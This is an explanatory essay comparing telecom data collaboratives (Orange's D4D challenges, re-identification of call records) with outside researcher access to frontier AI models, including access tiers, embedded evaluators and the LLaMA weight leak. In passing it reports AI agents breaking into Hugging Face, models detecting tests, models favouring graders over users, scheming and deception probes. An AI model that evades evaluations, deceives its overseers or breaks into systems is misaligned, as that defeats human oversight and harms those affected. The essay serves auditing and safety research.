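# Lessons from corporate data-sharing collaboratives for giving outside researchers access to frontier models

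## Call records, model weights and who asks for them

A data collaborative is an arrangement in which a company lets outsiders use its data for a public purpose. In *Mobile data challenges for human mobility analysis and humanitarian response*, Salah credits the concept to Verhulst and Young, who describe public and private bodies working together to improve how they collect, share and use data. Mobile operators have run some of the best-documented examples. Since about 2010 they have let researchers study logs of phone use to help with disaster relief, epidemic control and development planning.

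Safety researchers are now making a similar request of companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. They want to examine the models and the records of how the companies trained them. The companies have promised more outside scrutiny but do not want to lose control of their models.

### What a call record contains

An operator logs a call detail record each time a customer makes or receives a call or a text, or opens a data session. It does so mainly to work out the bill. Flowminder's *Introduction to mobile phone data*, from a non-profit that analyses operators' data for relief and development work, lists the main fields: the caller's number, the other party's number, the type of event, the time, and the cell (the patch of ground one antenna covers) that carried it. Three invented lines for one subscriber might look like this:

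| Subscriber | Other party | Event | Time | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5550142 | 5550187 | Call, 4 minutes | Tuesday 06:50 | R-31 |
| 5550142 | 5550119 | Text | Tuesday 11:20 | H-07 |
| 5550142 | none | Data session | Tuesday 23:05 | R-31 |

A separate list gives the location of each cell. Suppose R-31 covers a hillside suburb and H-07 the harbour. The log does not include the content of the call or the text, but anyone reading it could guess that this person sleeps in the suburb and works at the harbour. One day of entries is weak evidence, but a few weeks would be enough to be sure. Analysts do the same for millions of people at once. Salah explains that they estimate a person's workplace from where that person phones most often during working hours, and their home from early-morning and late-night calls.

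Replacing the phone number with a random code leaves that pattern intact, so the field has worried from early on about re-identification (working out who a record is about after names and numbers have been removed). But the location is only approximate, because the record places a phone somewhere near a tower, not at an address. Towers are typically less than a few hundred metres apart in cities and sometimes tens of kilometres apart in rural areas.

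Operators also hold finer data, because a phone exchanges signals with the network every few seconds or minutes whenever it is switched on. Many operators find this data too expensive to store and process, so call detail records remain the main source.

### Why relief agencies ask for them

After a disaster, an agency needs to know how many people have moved and where they went. Field surveys, registration at evacuation centres and interviews take days or weeks to produce an estimate, according to Idzalika, who works on a UN Global Pulse project that uses phone data in humanitarian response. The baseline population counts are often out of date too. When the World Economic Forum's *How mobiles could aid disaster response* appeared in 2014, the most recent censuses in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Madagascar and Pakistan dated from 1984, 1993 and 1998. Even a recent census counts residents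 at one moment and doesn't show how they move through the week or the year.

Phone records fill part of this gap without extra data collection. Operators generate them "regardless of phone types" (Flowminder, *Mobility data to support interventions*), so they include farmers with basic handsets as well as smartphone owners. Location data from apps is more precise but only covers people who own a smartphone, use the app and leave location sharing on. *Mobile data for humanitarian action* (Colquhoun, Lozano and colleagues, 2026), a report for the GSMA, the operators' trade association, reviewed more than 70 humanitarian uses of mobile data and found that most relied on call detail records.

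One of the first large demonstrations followed the Haiti earthquake of January 2010. *Improved Response to Disasters and Outbreaks by Tracking Population Movements* (Bengtsson and colleagues, 2011) used phone records to estimate that 630,000 people left the capital, Port-au-Prince, within 19 days. The data covered 282 million calls from 2.8 million phones, according to *Can Mobile Phone Data Improve Emergency Response to Natural Disasters?*, a commentary on the work. The destinations matched those in a later UN household survey and differed greatly from the official estimates that relief operations were using at the time.

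The better numbers came too late. *Rapid and Near Real-Time Assessments of Population Displacement Using Mobile Phone Data* reports that responders received the first analyses four months after the earthquake. When cholera broke out in Haiti later that year, Bengtsson and colleagues delivered results within 12 hours of receiving the data. This suggests that the computation was quick and that the earlier delay came largely from arranging access and working out a method.

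The records also underrepresent children, old people, women and the poorest, who use phones less, so the estimates will be off if these groups move differently from everyone else. Another problem is that some people away from home are not displaced. Idzalika's team tested this on Super Typhoon Ragasa, which hit the northern Philippines in September 2025. A simple count of people away from their usual place overstated displacement by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points on weekdays because it included commuters. That error is large relative to the team's corrected estimate that 6.5% of people were displaced out of the coastal town of Aparri two days after landfall.

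Some newer uses go beyond counting movements. In Togo, researchers used a machine-learning model to estimate who was poorest from calling patterns and airtime purchases, and an emergency cash programme used the estimates to prioritise recipients. Colquhoun and colleagues report that this reduced the wrongful exclusion of poor people by 4% to 21% compared with choosing recipients by area. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and international organisations used aggregated mobility figures from more than 40 countries, but few institutions continued to do so afterwards.

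### What a model consists of

The model behind a chatbot consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting each one slightly in whichever direction improves the output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it by training it further.

When a user types a message, the model turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. In its simplest form, a layer computes h = f(Wx), where x is the incoming list, W is a grid of weights, f is a fixed function and h is the list passed to the next layer. The values in h, called activations, change with each text the model processes, while W stays the same. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for each possible next word or word fragment,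 picks one, and repeats the process.

Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. Many current models generate text on the way to an answer, which is called raw reasoning or the chain of thought. Customers often see only a summary of it, or nothing. A model's internals are its activations, checkpoints, raw reasoning and training records.

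Someone with a chat window has black-box access, meaning inputs and outputs only. White-box access extends to the weights or activations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, sets out why black-box tests of a finished model are not enough:

- Companies use models internally long before release, and some of the worst failures may happen then. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.
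- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff run the model. A chat window reveals nothing about that.
- A model may detect that it is in a test and behave differently. The answers alone cannot distinguish good behaviour from good behaviour under observation, whereas raw reasoning or activations sometimes can.

Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach much the same view in *Frontier AI Auditing*, though Apollo staff are among the paper's 48 authors. Even given Apollo's interest, it seems hard to dispute the paper's point that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a company's tests, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

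Researchers also cannot answer some questions from one finished model, even in principle. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) goes on, models can increasingly favour the preferences of whatever grades them over users' instructions. Researchers have to compare checkpoints to see a tendency grow during training.

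### How the two assets differ

Papers on call records and papers on model access seldom refer to each other, so most of this comparison is inferred from the two sets of papers separately.

Misuse of call records harms the people in them, who never opted in to location tracking and may not know about the research. Colquhoun and colleagues observe that the people whose data relief agencies most need are often those with the most to fear from its misuse. Movement patterns can reveal border crossings and informal settlements, and in a war they can have intelligence value. The operator risks its reputation and a legal penalty, but not the physical danger that people in hiding face.

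A leak of model weights first harms the company, because someone else then has the product of an expensive training run. It may also harm the public, since a thief can train away the model's refusals and run it without monitoring. How much that matters depends on what the model can do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping malicious actors as reasons for keeping some safety information from the public. The contrast with call records is not perfectly clean, because training data and conversation logs can also contain personal information.

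Call records also go stale in a way that weights do not. The first Haiti analyses described the displacement well but came too late to help the early response. Their potential for harm fades more slowly, since people keep the same homes and jobs for years. A model loses commercial value as better ones appear, and Brundage and colleagues count a system as "frontier" only while it is no more than a year behind the best. But a stolen copy remains as capable as it was on the day of the theft, so it can still do the same damage later unless defences have improved.

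The difference that matters most for access is that analysts can aggregate call records. An aggregate is a statistic over many subscribers, such as the number who moved between two districts in a day. An agency that needs only that number can get it without any individual's record leaving the operator. Aggregates can answer many humanitarian questions, but not all. The Togo programme, for example, had to score individuals.

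A company can't blur model weights the way it can blur call records and still have a useful model. Engineers often round weights to fewer digits to save memory, and the rounded model usually works nearly as well, for thieves and researchers alike. Adding enough noise to make the weights useless to a thief would also ruin a researcher's experiments. A company can still release summaries of what it knows about a model, and Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. However, summaries may serve a safety researcher less well than a demographer. A demographer mapping displacement needs the overall pattern and can leave out a few travellers, but a safety researcher looking for deception may need a single transcript in a million, which an average would hide.

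Call records and model weights are both files, so someone can copy them and leave the originals in place. The owner may never learn that a copy exists unless a log captured the transfer, and no contract can guarantee getting the copy back. A cap on how much data can leave a building in a day should protect weights much better than it protects phone subscribers, because a small fragment of a model's weights is close to worthless, while even a few stolen call records expose the people in them.

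Relief researchers study the operator's customers, and the operator usually has little to lose from what they find, but safety researchers study the developer's own product and conduct, where a bad finding could delay a release or drive customers away. An AI company therefore has a motive for restricting access that an operator mostly lacks, and it can be hard to tell from outside whether a given restriction protects the weights or the company's image.

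### Where access stands in late 2026

Most outsiders have black-box access. Brundage and colleagues found in December 2025 that this was true of most evaluators and that white-box access was "highly limited". Some evaluators have since gained more access. Companies gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A METR team now has employee-like access at Anthropic. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, puts the team at six people. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations in November. These assessors work on agreed questions and are not free to study whatever interests them.

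Academics still rarely get open-ended access to closed (unpublished) model weights. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) found that many developers let researchers query and fine-tune models through an online interface, but that deeper access to models, internal data and documentation was unavailable. Developers also chose who got access, so they could favour research that suited their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. The embedded places that Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced have all gone to specialist evaluators and firms, not universities.

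## Deciding how much access a research question needs

Once a company agrees to give a researcher access, they have to decide what the researcher will see. People working on corporate data sharing and on frontier model access have both drawn up lists of options, and the list for phone data is older.

### Four ways to use phone data

*On the privacy-conscientious use of mobile phone data* (de Montjoye, Gambs and colleagues, 2018) describes four models for using such data. Its 21 authors came from mobile operators, universities, UN bodies and Flowminder, among others. The paper covers only projects whose end users need statistics, so a programme like Togo's, which scores individuals, would seem to fall outside all four models.

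In limited release, the operator alters a set of records and gives researchers a copy under contract. The operator might include only a sample of subscribers, give each one a new code from time to time, and slightly blur the times and tower positions. Researchers still see individual movement trails. Once the copy has left, the operator has no technical control over it, so only the alterations and the contract protect subscribers. The main danger is that someone could identify a subscriber by matching a trail to location information from elsewhere. De Montjoye and colleagues recommend this model for exploratory work by small or medium-sized groups of moderately trusted researchers, and the operator Orange used it for its research challenges.

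Under remote access, the records stay on the operator's machines and researchers log in to analyse them. The researchers see nearly raw data, perhaps with only phone numbers and other direct identifiers removed, but they can export only aggregates. The operator decides who logs in, monitors what they do and checks what they export. A researcher could still identify one person but would find it very hard to copy everyone's records. Flowminder worked this way after the Nepal earthquake, with a small number of registered analysts.

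In a question-and-answer system, the researcher submits code, the system runs it on the underlying records, and the researcher gets back a checked answer without seeing the records. The answer might be, for example, that 3,159 people travelled from city A to city B between two dates. The system can reject answers based on too few people, add noise and log every question. It can also limit users to a bank of open-source algorithms, as in the OPAL project. This approach suits larger numbers of users.

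With pre-computed indicators, the operator calculates statistics in advance, such as the number of users near each tower over time or the flow of people between districts, and releases them, sometimes to everyone. These figures protect individuals because they are far removed from any one person's records. They protect groups less, since figures about where an ethnic or religious minority goes could still lead to discrimination.

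Researchers with remote access usually see more than those given a copy, because an operator that keeps the records on its own machines has less reason to degrade them first. Since remote access reveals more, de Montjoye and colleagues reserve it for highly trusted researchers and would give the altered copy to people they trust less.

### Levels of access to a model

The equivalent debate about AI models goes back to *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023). Bucknall and Trager recorded what access each of 66 safety papers had used and interviewed 12 researchers. They sorted access into five kinds: sampling (sending prompts and reading replies), fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples), inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background material such as training data and checkpoints.

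Needs varied a lot by field. Papers that tested what models can do mostly relied on sampling. Almost 75% of papers on making models more honest or helpful involved fine-tuning, and papers on how models work inside made the most use of inspecting and modifying internals. These counts probably understate what researchers need, because they leave out projects that nobody could run for lack of access. Seven interviewees, all academics, said they chose projects based on the access available.

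*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. A model accepts far too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and they can't separate the model from the filters around it. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code and training data, and "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights.

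Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on what black-box access can do. They called it the necessary minimum and argued that it suits AI well because auditors can easily repeat queries and the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. The second point looks weaker now that models can sometimes recognise a test, which Apollo Research (2026) gives as a reason for white-box access.

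Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, combined earlier categories into three levels, designed to fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes everything below it:

- Level 1 lets evaluators query a model before release, along with its checkpoints and a version without refusal training. They can read its raw reasoning and switch its safety filters off. They get basic facts about training and safeguards, and at least 20 business days.
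- Level 2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities behind each word, and the safety filters' responses. The developer also describes its own tests in detail.
- Level 3 adds the ability to view and change activations, and to see gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect a result. Evaluators can fine-tune towards an objective they define, and they receive full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data. They have more than 20 business days.

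Level 1, which the paper calls "black-box", gives researchers much more than a chat window. In January 2026, access in practice fell short of even level 1. External evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Researchers also define the levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count most of it as grey-box, so two contracts could both promise "grey-box access" and grant different permissions. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends a shared set of tiers. Until there is one, it seems safer for a contract to list each permission separately.

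### Where the two lists match

De Montjoye and colleagues expected their models to work for some other kinds of data, but they were thinking of data like web browsing records. The matching below is an inference from the two lists.

| Phone data | What the researcher gets | Nearest equivalent for a model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-computed indicators | Released statistics | Test results the developer publishes; below level 1 | The results concern the developer's own product, and it chooses which to publish |
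| Question-and-answer | Checked answers to submitted code | Level 1, plus the word probabilities from level 2 | The researcher reads individual replies, not aggregates; level 2 also allows fine-tuning |
| Remote access | Nearly raw records on the operator's machines | Level 3, through an interface or on site | The researcher can also change activations and retrain the model |
| Limited release | An altered copy of the records | A copy of the weights; not included in any level | Weights altered enough to be safe are no longer useful |

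Safety researchers can learn about a model by fine-tuning it or changing its activations. For example, they can switch off one part of the calculation and see whether the answer changes. Phone data has no counterpart to this, because editing a call record only makes it false.

Remote access to phone records protects subscribers largely by controlling what leaves the operator's machines. That control isn't enough for a model, because a version without refusals can do harm even if it never leaves the developer's machines. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses such a model to help with a cyberattack. A developer would therefore need to control who can use each altered version, and probably to delete it when the project ends.

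### Measuring how much access an audit needs

Most of this debate has relied on argument and examples. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much access an audit needs. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out an audit using only the information available to an auditor. They varied how far into the model the probe's access reached, how many queries it got, and how large the probe was. They ran every combination 64 times, on three different audits.

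The first audit estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, a common measure of fairness. It used 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into two classes). Extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe was reasonably large, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is calculated from outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them.

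In the second, the probe had to detect a cheating developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it rated a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With access only to the model's final prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction raised the probe's score by 0.08 on average, and access to the model's internal, or "hidden", layers raised it by about 0.11 more. An auditor who depends on a company's interface has to trust that it returns the model's real responses, and this result suggests that more queries won't remove that need.

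The third audit is the closest to current safety concerns. The probe had to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, and it was scored in the same way. Without access to the hidden layers, it averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. With access to only the hidden layer nearest the output, it reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so an auditor might get most of the benefit from a small part of what level 3 offers.

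But the models had been instructed to tell those lies. When Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on other kinds of lie, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model deliberately picks a different answer from its usual one, the probe for Meta's Llama model scored 0.49. More access sometimes made the results worse, possibly because the probe had learned the quirks of its training examples.

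The experiments are too limited for these numbers to serve as exact access requirements. Two of the three audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and a better method might reveal more with the same access. The experiments also didn't test access to weights or training data, which can matter a great deal. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with access to both found a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to an online interface did not. The general finding that the access an audit needs depends heavily on its question seems most likely to hold up.

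### Three questions worked through

Whether a model refuses dangerous requests is mostly a level 1 question, close to question-and-answer in the table. The researcher sends dangerous requests and counts refusals. An ordinary account may be enough to test the product as customers use it. Switching off the filters shows whether the model itself refuses or the filters block the requests, and raw reasoning helps to tell a refusal from inability. Testing whether refusals survive retraining requires level 2, because the researcher has to retrain the model. This matters most if customers can fine-tune the model or someone might steal the weights.

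To study whether a model hides its reasoning, a researcher needs at least the raw reasoning, which is still level 1, and can check it against what the model then does. Reading the reasoning isn't enough if it looks fine but doesn't reflect the calculation that produced the answer. The researcher would then have to look at activations, and preferably change some of them to see which ones affect the answer, which requires level 3. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest starting with the layer nearest the output. They also suggest caution when a probe finds no deception, because a probe trained on known lies may miss an unfamiliar kind.

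Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) states the underlying claim more precisely: if a model were reasoning about subverting its developers, someone would detect it. To support that claim, an evaluator must also know how the company monitors its models.

Even level 3 access is not enough to determine whether training rewarded deception. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains that evaluators can use checkpoints to test whether a model behaves deceptively partway through training, but not to find out whether it did so in the training exercises and was rewarded for it. That requires examining the exercises, the model's attempts at them and the scores it received. Level 3 includes a breakdown of the training data but not those attempts and scores.

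Apollo Research would also want a log of what developers changed when they saw something wrong. If developers respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning, each fix may be sensible, but after enough rounds the process becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

The phone-data models fit this third question best. Training attempts are somewhat like phone records, in that there are a great many of them and a company can search them without handing them over. One of Apollo Research's proposals is a question-and-answer system in which the evaluator writes instructions for a grading model, the developer runs the model over the training data, and the evaluator receives only the scores. Apollo Research expects that evaluators would almost certainly need to see some raw data to refine their instructions,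 and suggests that the developer could return just the highest-scoring examples. A phone operator's system, by contrast, would withhold an answer based on only a few people.

### The case for the least sufficient access

Bucknall and Trager argue that researchers should get only the access their proposed project requires, and that the most sensitive kinds should go only to people who have earned more trust. The main reason is that each permission, even one that looks harmless, adds a way for something to leak. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could use word probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. A narrow request also takes less staff time to supervise and is probably easier for a company to approve.

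This assumes researchers can list their needs in advance, which they can't do for some of the most important questions. According to Apollo Research, developers have little reason to open their training records to outsiders who lack a proven method, but outsiders can't develop the method without seeing the records. Surprises during a project cause a similar difficulty. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they couldn't query the model involved.

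*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes shifting the burden of proof to the developer when evaluators working inside a company ask for further information. The developer would have to grant each request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share. This would make it easier to follow up unexpected findings.

Researchers who use mobile phone data have run into the same problem. An operator can usually anonymise a dataset only once, so before a limited release it has to foresee every use of the copy. If it blurs a detail that a later question depends on, researchers may be unable to answer that question. Remote access makes such mistakes easier to correct because the fuller records are still available.

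The least-access rule seems right for established tests, such as counting refusals, where people know what the work involves. It suits exploratory work poorly if the initial permissions can't be expanded. It is more practical to start with less sensitive material and extend access as the method improves. Apollo Research suggests beginning with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints. Researchers can also develop methods on openly available models, as Goyal and colleagues did, although several of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees warned in 2023 that some abilities appeared only in the largest closed models. Either way, the agreement should include a procedure for requesting more access partway through.

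## Giving researchers their own copy

Orange gave researchers copies of phone records in 2012 and 2014, and Meta gave researchers copies of a language model's weights in 2023. Both companies chose who could have a copy and set written terms. Orange's data appears to have stayed with the researchers who received it, but Meta's model was on public file-sharing networks about a week after its release.

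### Orange's Data for Development challenges

In 2012 Orange, a French operator with about five million customers in Côte d'Ivoire, invited research teams around the world to find uses for its call records there. Teams could pick any subject related to development and quality of life, according to the call for entries that Davies (2012) forwarded in *Data for development challenge*. In *Data for Development*, Blondel, Esch and colleagues (2012) also gave a scientific reason for the release, their worry about a "new digital divide" between researchers who can get such data and those who can't.

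Teams applied with a research proposal. Smoreda (2017) explains in *Telcos data for development*, a presentation from Orange's research arm, that Orange admitted only research institutions, and only after they had signed its terms. In *Data Prizes and Challenges as Data Collaboratives*, Berens and Verhulst (2015) report that the terms for the later challenge in Senegal required participants to keep the data confidential forever and to settle any dispute in a Dakar court under Senegalese law.

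More recently, the operator Orange set further terms for a 2023 challenge that used aggregated app traffic from French cities. Participants could not pass the data to anyone else without written consent, and had to destroy their copies within a week if Orange told them to. Orange could also ask a judge for an emergency order without first proving a loss, because compensation is of little use once confidential data has leaked. Orange could enforce these terms only if it found out about a breach, which is hard when the copies are on other people's computers.

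Besides relying on the contract, Orange altered the records before sharing them. The Ivorian records covered 2.5 billion calls and texts over 150 days. Orange's local subsidiary replaced the phone numbers with codes, and its Paris laboratory then reduced the records to four datasets. *D4D-Senegal* (de Montjoye, Smoreda and colleagues, 2014) describes three datasets for Senegal, drawn from a year of records on more than nine million phone numbers.

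| Dataset | Côte d'Ivoire, 2012 | Senegal, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between antennas | Hourly totals for five months | Hourly totals for a year |
| Detailed trails | 50,000 people in each two-week period, with the antenna they used | About 300,000 people in each two-week period, with the antenna site they used |
| Long trails | 500,000 people for five months, with only the sub-prefecture (one of 255 districts) | 146,352 people for a year, with only the arrondissement (one of 123 districts) |
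| Contact networks | Who was in touch with whom around 5,000 people | None |

The trails showed either precise locations over a short period or approximate locations over a long one. Orange drew a new sample every two weeks and gave everyone in it a new code, so that nobody could link a person's trails across periods. It also shifted the antennas' positions slightly. In Côte d'Ivoire this was to protect Orange's commercial interests, and in Senegal it was also meant to make people harder to identify.

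Because of sampling, most Ivorian customers were probably never in the detailed trails. Each sample contained about 1% of customers, so over ten periods a customer's chance of appearing at least once was 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The same calculation for Senegal, which had larger samples and 25 periods, gives a chance of more than 50%. The Senegalese data was coarser in some ways, with times rounded down to ten minutes instead of one, but it exposed a much larger share of customers.

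About 260 universities and laboratories registered for the Ivorian challenge and more than 80 submitted results, according to UN Data Revolution's *Data 4 Development (D4D)* (2014). Capacity4dev's *Spurring development and combating disease* describes two of the winners. A team from the University of Birmingham modelled an epidemic and found that information campaigns, such as reminders to boil water, could prevent more illness than quarantine. An IBM team used people's movements to plan better bus routes.

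These were useful ideas, but Smoreda reports that nobody managed to put any of the projects into practice in Côte d'Ivoire. Orange changed the format for Senegal, choosing five themes, asking ministries to supply questions, and setting up an ethics panel of outside experts. According to Data Collaboratives' *Orange Telecom Data for Development Challenge*, outside experts reviewed the proposals and flagged those with substantial ethical risks.

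The Senegal challenge drew about 60 submissions. Six projects then received Gates Foundation grants and access to the complete database. One project estimated that each traveller infected with malaria led to 1.2 new cases at their destination, and its author presented the results to the national malaria programme. This suggests that the cut-down copies worked well for finding promising ideas but less well for follow-up work.

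### Why removing names was not enough

A phone trail can identify someone even if it has no name or number attached. The invented subscriber from earlier lives in the hillside suburb and works at the harbour. Thousands of people may make that journey, but far fewer of them were also near the stadium at three on Saturday and at a clinic across town on Tuesday morning. Someone who knows those four facts could look for the one trail that fits them all and then see where else the subscriber went.

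*Unique in the Crowd*, a 2013 paper by de Montjoye, Hidalgo, Verleysen and Blondel, measured how often a few known locations single out one person in a dataset. The data covered 1.5 million people over 15 months and gave each person's location by the hour and the nearest antenna. Four randomly chosen points singled out 95% of people, according to MIT Media Lab's summary, *The Privacy Bounds of Human Mobility*.

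Blurring the data helps, but a persistent attacker can make up for it by collecting more points, meaning times and places where a person is known to have been. In *Enabling Humanitarian Use of Mobile Phone Data*, de Montjoye, Kendall and Kerry (2014) estimated that if antennas were grouped about 17 at a time and times were recorded only as 12-hour periods, four points in a month would single out about 20% of people, and ten points about 55%. They proposed combining this with a new 5% sample of subscribers every month. An attacker with four points on one person would then have roughly a 1% chance of finding that person in a given month (0.05 × 0.20). In this example, sampling reduces the risk by more than blurring does, although it does not protect the people in the sample.

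Re-identifying someone also takes more than singling out a trail, because the attacker must already know where that person was, perhaps from social media posts or a travel schedule. This information is much harder to collect for a whole population than for one person, so the main danger is to someone an attacker is already interested in, such as a journalist or a former partner.

Before releasing its Ivorian data, Orange gave a preliminary version to two security researchers, Sharad and Danezis, to test under a non-disclosure agreement. Their paper, *De-anonymizing D4D Datasets*, concentrated on the contact networks. Each network showed one customer, that customer's contacts, and those contacts' own contacts. Someone who appeared in two networks had a different code in each, which was supposed to stop anyone from joining the networks.

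Sharad and Danezis got around this by using the pattern of links. For each direct contact in a network, they listed how many links each of that person's own contacts had. Two people with many contacts almost never have the same list, so a list that appears in two networks very probably belongs to the same person. This method matched more than 98% of the direct contacts that two networks shared. For people further out, it was right between 56% and 96% of the time, even after they left out everyone with ten or fewer contacts.

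These success rates come from a network of emails, which Sharad and Danezis split in the same way as Orange's data. They show that the anonymisation was weak, but not exactly how well the attack would work on phone records. The attack also doesn't identify anyone by itself. It joins the smaller networks into a larger one, where an attacker who recognises a few people can start to work out who the others are.

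Some of the other weaknesses could be exploited without any clever method. A village may have only one antenna and one or two people who make a great many calls, so a neighbour could recognise them in the data without matching their trail against anything online. Sharad and Danezis noted that few people in the country had much of an online presence, so an outsider might find nothing to match a trail against.

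Orange changed the data after receiving their advice. In the preliminary version, each two-week sample covered 10% of customers, so about 65% of customers would have appeared at least once, compared with about 10% in the final version. The final contact networks also left out the number and length of calls. Some weaknesses probably remained. For instance, the long trails located calls only by district but gave their times to the minute, so a friend who knew exactly when someone had made several calls could probably have found that person's trail.

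All of this shows what someone could have done with the data. There is no public record of any participant identifying a customer or passing on a dataset. That is only mildly reassuring, because Orange couldn't watch how researchers used their copies, and customers could not have known if someone had identified their records.

How much risk is acceptable depends on what the data is for. In the same 2014 article, de Montjoye and colleagues argue that strict rules give too much weight to a limited risk of re-identification and to "unclear harm", and too little to benefits such as controlling an outbreak. This argument is persuasive for an epidemic but less so for the first Orange challenge, which used the records of people in a country recovering from years of political instability and led to no working project there. Taylor (2016), in *No place to hide*, treats the risks to people in low-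 and middle-income countries as a pressing problem with this kind of research.

### Meta's LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Most leading developers at the time offered their newest models only through a chat window or an online interface. Meta instead offered the weights to academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories, and decided on applications case by case. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that limited access was holding back research into why such models produce biased, toxic or false text.

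The following Friday, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called the model the most powerful then available to the public. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta now had the worst of both worlds, since the model was still fairly closed to ordinary people but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

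Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed each approved applicant to use the model for non-commercial research. The licence was personal and non-transferable, and Meta could revoke it. These terms gave Meta a claim against whoever leaked the files, if it could identify that person. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked copy contained a code meant for tracing leaks, and that Meta had taken no visible action in the first few days.

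People who downloaded the files from 4chan had never agreed to the licence, so Meta had to rely on copyright instead, and it is unclear whether copyright protects numbers that a computer has calculated during training. On 20 March, Meta sent GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) about a project called llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to the project and its copies, 403 repositories in all. But the model was also on BitTorrent, where users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single site could take it down.

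Meta publicly defended its approach, telling Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process but that the release still balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) asked Meta in a letter how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether it had considered an online interface or a restricted environment on its own machines.

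The senators could point to only minor harm. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had withdrawn a chatbot built on it because it gave wrong and troubling answers. The senators gave more weight to what the model could do. For example, it would write a message in which a fraudster posed as someone's son and asked for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. As with Orange, the evidence of weakness was much stronger than the evidence of harm, although in Meta's case the copy had actually leaked.

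Meta then opened access beyond researchers when it released Llama 2 in July 2023. The new licence also allowed commercial use, and only companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. This made the leak largely irrelevant to Meta's later models, since most people could get the weights from Meta anyway.

### Why a leak matters more for weights

If Orange's Ivorian files had leaked, someone looking for a particular customer would have had about a 10% chance of finding a detailed trail, which would have covered two weeks of movements. Meta's LLaMA files did leak, and they worked as well for strangers as for approved researchers. Before sharing its files, Orange had reduced the damage a leak could do, and Meta had no equivalent step.

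The number of recipients matters too, because it takes only one to leak a file. If each of 100 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Orange's data probably stayed with the researchers because hardly anyone else wanted it. LLaMA appealed to many hobbyists, and to potential criminals. So the apparent success of Orange's contracts is weak evidence that similar contracts would protect a popular model.

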